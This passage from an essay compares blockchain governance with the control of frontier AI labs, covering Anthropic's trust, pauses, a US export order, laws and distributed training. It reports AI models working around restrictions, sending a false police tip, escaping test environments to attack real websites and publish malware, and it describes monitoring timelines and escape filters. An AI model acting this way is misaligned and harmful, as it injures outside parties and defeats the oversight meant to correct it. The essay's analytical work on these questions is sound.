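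The founders can also contest one of the trust's four seats. If the trust fills that seat, or dismisses its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one of the founders, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which may be too strong. With the employees' help, the founders could deny the trust its fourth seat, but that would leave three directors on each side, and the founders would prevail only if the chief executive can still break ties. Even so, Anthropic's employees have a formal version of the influence that OpenAI's employees exercised by threatening to resign.

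Accounts of the trust's powers differ. A Wall Street Journal report, republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can presumably stop a decision only by advising directors or replacing them, which would be slow in an emergency. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no rule requiring the company to let its board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

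The people affected by Claude cannot replace Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors under an agreement the company has not published. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put safety ahead of profit without fear that disappointed investors will sue. But under Delaware corporate law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, and at a listed company of this size they need about $2 million in stock. Someone injured by Claude could still bring an ordinary claim against the company, and would know whom to sue, which is often unclear with a DAO.

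### Pauses, and actions nobody noticed

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks. Altman said at the time that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that such training now takes place without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

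A centralized lab can order a pause much faster than any blockchain vote, and Arbitrum's council took four hours at its fastest. But someone must first notice the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules under which automatic monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore act for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The rules did not prevent the September incident, which happened a month after OpenAI announced them.

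The pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes stop work even when stopping hurts it, which THORChain's validators refused to do in 2025. OpenAI lost time against its rivals but little income, because it could keep selling its existing models while it stopped training new ones. If a company withdrew a profitable model, that would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic did not yet know everything Claude had done when it argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved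 murders to a Philadelphia police website.

The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A system for halting AI quickly would not have helped during those two months, because nobody knew about the problem.

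Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that four models had reached the open internet during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the software library that the Bittensor thief had used in 2024.

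In its assessment, Anthropic pointed out that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and had not tried to hide what they did. But it also reported that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that looks for attempts to escape a test and, if it finds one, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

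Outsiders know about these incidents mainly because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found, including a transcript that others can analyse. If Anthropic had not disclosed the false tip, the Philadelphia police would have had a piece of spam and no reason to connect it with Claude. Outsiders cannot search the 481 million transcripts for anything Anthropic missed, whereas anyone could trace the Bybit thieves' transfers from one account to the next on a public ledger.

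### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

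The government had apparently learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no company could make its safeguards perfect, so applying the government's standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

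The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, so outsiders could not judge who was right. It was also unclear why the government had chosen Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected the government was singling it out.

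The order's legal basis was also doubtful. In opinions from 2009 to 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the restrictions ended through negotiation after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

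Advocates of decentralized AI saw the shutdown as proof of their case. In *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*, Jones (2026) called the episode the entire argument for decentralized AI and noted that the price of a related token had risen about 30% within 12 hours. Some European lawmakers were also alarmed and described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

The advocates are right that customers of centralized labs have limited means of exit. Customers who had built their work around Fable lost access to the model overnight and could not take a copy elsewhere, although Anthropic's older models still worked. But token voting would not have protected them. The US government cannot easily enforce an order against a model that people have already downloaded, but it can enforce one against a model on a known operator's servers. Both are true whether a company or a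 DAO is in charge. The rise in the token's price shows only what traders expected.

The episode is weaker evidence that decentralized AI would be safer. If Fable had been as dangerous as the government feared, a single letter would have removed it from hundreds of millions of users in one evening, which would have been impossible with open weights. The best objection is to how the government used its power. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. Such a process could be almost as fast in an emergency and would let outsiders challenge mistakes.

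### Laws and promises

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Compliance was voluntary, but Anthropic's models had been under an order for two weeks, so OpenAI had good reason to suspect that refusing might lead to a similar order. This makes the restriction harder to classify as voluntary or compulsory than other controls.

| Control | Legally binding? | What it provides |
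|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, but lawyers dispute whether they cover remote use of a model | The government can require a licence, as it did in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Companies must publish safety rules, follow them and report the gravest incidents |
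| White House accord | No | Six companies promise safety teams and outside auditors |

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission had not yet punished a lab at the beginning of December, but Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers would cover the models that labs sell but not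 the experiments in which these incidents happened.

California's law makes some of the companies' promises legally binding. Each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking it. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the Californian and European laws. The incidents that companies must report under California's law mainly involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so the law probably did not require Anthropic to tell anyone about the false tip.

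The White House accord, which companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Outside auditors could greatly reduce the labs' control of information, because they could see records that the public cannot. But their effect will depend on what the companies let them see and publish, and the companies will choose their own auditors. In early December it was too soon to judge the results.

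Going public also made some disclosure about Anthropic's business mandatory, because American securities law punishes listed companies that mislead investors about important facts. But that law protects investors, and an incident can matter a great deal to someone who owns no shares without being large enough to affect the value of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

### Asking the public

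Both companies have also asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, Anthropic's name for the list of principles it uses to train a model. The sample resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used pol.is, the software that Buterin praised, to vote on one another's suggestions and add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

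The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, then reworded the ones with broad support as training instructions. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to disabled people. They then trained two similar models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias and did as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics.

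An Anthropic experiment gave encouraging evidence that ordinary people can write useful rules for an AI model. It had little practical effect because Anthropic treated it as research and did not have to adopt the result. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for the rights of disabled people.

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for outside experiments in public decision-making, and stated that the results would not be binding for the time being. It later consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and researchers compared their rankings with the document's recommendations. The rankings mostly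 matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI changed parts of the document, postponed some suggestions and rejected others.

These consultations gave each participant an equal voice and reached many more people than the 57 accounts that voted on Compound's Proposal 289. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. They asked how a model should talk to its users, and did not ask whether to build a more powerful one or when to withdraw one from sale.

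## What carries over from ledgers to AI models

The public consultations at Anthropic and OpenAI left every decision to the companies. A blockchain vote can be binding, but nearly all binding votes so far have concerned money and software on a shared ledger. An AI model runs on somebody's own computers, anyone with its weights can copy it, and computers can't check its safety the way they check a payment. These differences weaken some of the evidence from cryptocurrency and strengthen the rest.

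### Enforcing a vote on other people's computers

If Alder's token holders vote to stop training a model, a smart contract can change the registry entry and stop paying the operators, but the operators have to switch off their own machines. Ethereum's users also had to install the 2016 fork themselves. They had a strong reason to follow the majority, because coins on a network that few people use are worth little. An operator who keeps training a forbidden model in private loses only Alder's payments.

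Alder could require operators to deposit tokens and confiscate the tokens of any that disobey. Blockchains do this routinely, because some offences leave proof, such as a validator's signatures on two conflicting versions of the ledger. Secret training may leave no such proof. If each operator deposits $100,000 and Alder has a 20% chance of catching a cheat, the expected penalty is $20,000, which deters only operators who would gain less than that by cheating.

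A network can also test the work it receives. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one network did this during a training run that Covenant AI organized on Bittensor. A validator applied a contributor's update to the model and measured whether the model then predicted small samples of text better. Each contributor had to train on assigned data. If an update improved predictions more on other data than on the assigned data, the contributor got a negative score, because the work was probably copied. This method has worked on a model with 72 billion parameters, but it doesn't show whether the contributor obeyed every instruction.

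Cryptographic proofs are stricter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that they can certify that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output. Checking a proof usually takes much less computing power than rerunning the program, but producing one generally takes far more. That makes proofs poorly suited to training runs that already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

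Secure hardware is closer to practical use. A protected part of the chip runs the program and signs a statement of what it ran. Companies already use such hardware to assemble nearly half of Ethereum's blocks. But users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody with physical access to the chip can tamper with it.

Proofs and secure hardware can show what one machine did, but not that another machine is idle. An operator could prove that a server ran Alder's approved model while running the forbidden one on another server. These tools are therefore much better at confirming that people did approved work properly than at enforcing a ban.

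Token holders still control the money. By cutting off payments, they could probably end a large training run, because contributors have to pay for chips and electricity. Cutting off payments would do much less to stop people from using a finished model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

When a ledger forks, its community divides, so if 200 of a network's 1,000 shops leave, each side has fewer places to spend its coins. The people who left Bitcoin for Bitcoin Cash ended up with a much less valuable coin, and the prospect of such losses discourages forks. If 200 of Alder's 1,000 members leave with a copy of its AI model, both groups have a model that works as well as before, so those who leave do not face a similar loss. This makes leaving a better protection against bad management, but it also makes it easier to escape a safety rule.

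Hardware limits who can leave. Covenant-72B needs about 144 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which one or two high-end chips can provide. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest models of 2026 have about ten trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, such a model would need five terabytes, more than a third of the memory in a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips. An ordinary member could not run it alone, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could.

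Ethereum could return The DAO's money because the stolen ether was still on its ledger. But nobody can recall a model's published weights once others have downloaded them. Covenant released its model under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so people who had already downloaded the model lost nothing when Covenant left Bittensor. However, neither Covenant nor Bittensor could withdraw those copies if somebody discovered a serious danger in the model.

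Published models are also not far behind the best private ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series by a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open-weight model 6–7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability in October 2026. Withdrawing a closed model because it is too good at hacking may therefore only delay public access to a similar model by about half a year, though that is enough time to repair a lot of software.

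The case for a timelock is therefore stronger for releasing weights than for spending from a treasury. Suppose a two-week safety review costs Alder $500,000 a day in lost income, or $7 million in total, and a dangerous release would do $1 billion of harm. The review is worthwhile if it raises the chance of preventing that harm by more than 0.7 percentage points. A few people could safely have the power to suspend a model that runs only on Alder's own servers, because a suspension is easy to undo, but a release that nobody can undo should need many more people's agreement.

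### A model that no member can take away

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to share the work of running a model without giving anyone a full copy. The network splits the model into consecutive stages, and each participant holds one. A patient attacker could keep rejoining under new names and collect the stages one at a time. To prevent this, the network regularly changes neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out, so the model as a whole works the same but stages collected at different times don't work together.

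In a simple case, two stages multiply their input by 6 and then by 5, for a combined factor of 30. The network doubles the first number to 12 and halves the second to 2.5, so the combined factor is still 30. Someone who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it has 6 and 2.5, which give 15. Real models use large random matrices instead of single numbers.

In tests on two small models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 of these changes had almost no effect on the models' predictions. Changing the stages every 30 seconds slowed the models by 3%. An attacker needed at least 60% as much training text to repair a model assembled from mismatched stages as to train one from scratch.

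The design is meant to let contributors charge for access, but it would also affect safety. No operator would have a complete model to keep running if enough of the others stopped, so a vote to shut it down would be easier to enforce. But members could no longer leave with a working copy, which is their main protection if someone buys control of the vote. Alder would be more like Steem before Hive's founders copied it, except that nobody could copy Alder.

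### Checking a payment and judging a model

To check a bitcoin payment, a computer confirms that the signature is valid and that the sender has not already spent the coins. Every computer that follows the protocol gets the same answer, and its owner needs no expertise. These checks let Bitcoin's users refuse larger blocks in 2017.

No such check exists for the safety of a model. Suppose one in every 100,000 ways of asking gets a model to explain how to make a poison. A tester who tries 10,000 random phrasings has about a 90% chance of finding none that work. If people send the model a million such requests a day, about ten will get dangerous answers. Skilled testers search for weaknesses instead of choosing questions at random, but so do attackers. Experts can also disagree about how much danger an answer adds.

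Covenant's automatic scoring system could miss this problem because it rewarded updates that helped the model predict text, and an update could do that while also teaching the model something harmful. The system limited the size of each contributor's update, though, which made it harder for one person to change the model much. Covenant then fine-tuned the model for conversation itself, away from the network. Developers usually do much of their safety training at this stage, so the outsiders who supplied most of the computing power had little part in deciding how the finished model would treat its users.

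Companies also find it hard to judge their models. Anthropic, for example, took two months to discover the false police tip. But company staff can examine the model and its records full-time, while Alder's token holders would mostly have to trust specialists, as Compound's did when they hired OpenZeppelin to check proposals. Alder's holders would give specialists more power than Compound's did, because they would have even less chance of noticing when an AI specialist was wrong.

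### Harm to people without a vote

THORChain's validators allowed trade in stolen ether to continue while outsiders bore the losses. This problem applies even more to AI, because a model's users can defraud, impersonate or hack people who have never used it. Letting more token holders vote would not necessarily give the victims a say. Clifton and colleagues, who favour decentralized AI, cite an informal survey of 422 DAO participants in which 79% were men aged 20 to 40.

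Letting the affected people vote directly raises the question of who they are. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* points out that a model's users and victims do not live in one place, and that activists, academics and professionals are the most likely to attend public consultations. A majority can also mistreat a minority. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* gives the example of a mainly Catholic town voting on whether its Muslim residents may build a mosque. A model whose values followed majority opinion could treat minority views the same way.

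Inviting a wider range of people can also cause a revolt inside a company. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman spent two years trying to set up an ethics board at Google. The board Google appointed had nine outside members, who had no legal power to block anything. Campaigners objected to one member's remarks about gay and transgender people, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week.

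The institute's essay proposes giving more power to institutions that already exist. A medical licensing body could refuse to approve practices that rely on an unsafe AI tool, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital could decline to buy the tool. The proposal draws on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. She found that the arrangements that lasted, some for centuries, were run by people who used the resource and suffered if it failed.

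Ostrom's finding fits Sui, whose validators acted quickly to protect their own users. But professional bodies also have their own interests. A drivers' association might call self-driving cars unsafe because they threaten its members' jobs. And a hospital that refuses to buy a model protects its patients, but it doesn't protect people elsewhere from a stranger who uses the same model to attack them.

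### How far distributed training has come

A community would rely less on companies' promises if it could train a leading model itself. But chips normally exchange updates many times a minute during training, and home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed.

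Covenant's contributors exchanged far less data. Each trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes, then sent only the most important changes, in a form at least 146 times smaller than the original. Sending and combining the changes took about 70 seconds, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with an average of 17 in each round. But each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they exchanged their work through storage from one company, Cloudflare.

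The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. This is an engineering success, because strangers trained a model about as good as one of similar size trained in a large company's data centre. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and much stronger models have appeared since.

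Pluralis Research, a company that develops distributed training, opened its own training run to people with cheaper machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven stages.

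The company still had a privileged position. Its software controlled which machines could join. Only its machines combined the contributors' work, because a volunteer who disconnected at the wrong moment could have spoiled a round. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized. Pluralis's machines also saved the copies of each stage that newcomers downloaded, so the company could presumably have assembled the whole model.

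The table compares these runs with larger ones by the number of arithmetic operations. A standard estimate is six times the number of active parameters in the model times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on. For Covenant-72B, this is about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

| Training run | Who supplied the computers | Computing used, with Covenant-72B as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributor machines, plus Pluralis's own | 0.05 |
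| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved participants at once | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants | 1 |
| Marin 535B (planned) | A foundation's gift of computing time | 5 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 1,000 |
| Largest models of 2026 | Large AI companies | About 2,700 |

The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which listed it as the largest known run. The last row uses Nesov's estimate, which no company has confirmed. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two or three, distributed runs are still far behind.

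Distributed training runs could in theory catch up with those of leading companies. Epoch AI found that the largest distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading companies' runs. At those rates the gap shrinks by three-quarters each year, so a 2,700-fold gap would take almost six years to close. But to stay on that trend, distributed training would need a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, about 25 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

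The main obstacle to decentralized training is getting enough computers. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. Bitcoin is a more encouraging example, since miners have built about $30 billion worth of equipment, and that sum would pay for a data centre able to train a frontier model. A valuable token can therefore attract enough investment, at least when the work is as easy to check as Bitcoin mining. Epoch AI still thinks distributed projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

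If they did, governments would find it harder to stop dangerous training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centres are easy to detect and belong to a few companies, whereas a community training run could use computers almost anywhere. But using many sites does not by itself spread control. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could divide a training run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and that company would still make every decision.

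### Several developers instead of one

Buterin wants many AI developers mainly so that none can dominate the rest. Masley worries that AI could end powerful people's need for everyone else's work, which is one of democracy's supports. Leicht argues in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that in many AI catastrophe scenarios, political and economic institutions break down along the way. On this view, giving many people access to AI is a safety measure because it helps those institutions survive.

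This is the best argument for decentralization, and the failures of token voting do not refute it. But it supports having several strong developers, which does not require a DAO. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five American companies each had computing power equivalent to between 0.6 million and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, so the largest had less than three times as much as the smallest. Competition among these companies, and with the Chinese developers of open models, does far more to prevent domination than a network with a few hundred chips can. However, all five companies are under the same government, and the order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly that government can cut off access.

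Having more developers also means more people can make a disastrous mistake. If each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe that the others cannot contain, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a year is about 5% with five developers and about 39% with fifty. Whether that is worse than domination by one group depends on how likely each danger is and whether defences can improve quickly enough, neither of which can be determined from the record of cryptocurrency.

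Bitcoin's success in 2017 supports this argument less than it first appears to. Bitcoin resisted a powerful coalition because a change needed widespread consent, which many people could refuse to give. But when there are many AI developers, each can release a model without the others' consent. An arrangement closer to Bitcoin's would require several independent bodies to approve the release of dangerous weights. Leicht warns that governments could hardly regain control after giving it up, which is a reason to set up this requirement before the weights are public.

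### Checking a company without replacing it

Outsiders can also check a centralized developer without controlling it. Marin, a project to train AI models in public, publishes its code, experiments and training logs. In September 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the developers publicly predicted the model's score on a standard test before training finished. Anyone can compare the prediction with the result, so the developers cannot change their target without outsiders noticing.

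A company that keeps its weights private could use some of the same methods. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the model that outside auditors tested and use secure hardware to show customers that they are getting that version. This would reveal a secret substitution like the one at Tornado Cash without requiring a token or a vote. But the company could still run other versions internally, which is where several of the 2026 incidents happened.

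### Whether cryptocurrency is a fair test

Another possible reply is that crypto is an unusually harsh environment. Many holders buy tokens only to resell them, voters are often anonymous, and a successful attacker can take millions of dollars within minutes. A cooperative of hospitals or universities that governed a medical model would know its members and could sue them, so the vote buying at Compound is weak evidence about how it would behave. This reply does not apply to an AI network with a tradable token, such as Bittensor.

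Other failures had little to do with speculation. Few of Optimism's citizens voted even though nobody could buy their votes. THORChain's validators were protecting ordinary fee income, which any successful AI service would also have. Bybit's signers approved a theft because they all trusted the same website. The members of a hospital cooperative could make a similar mistake if they all trusted the same faulty safety report.

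Crypto is also easier to govern than AI in some respects. Its software can carry out the result of a vote automatically, anyone can check a transaction, and many of the people who lose money when something fails chose to take part. Communities that struggled under those conditions would probably find it harder to govern a powerful model, unless they had a better reason to pay attention than most token holders have.
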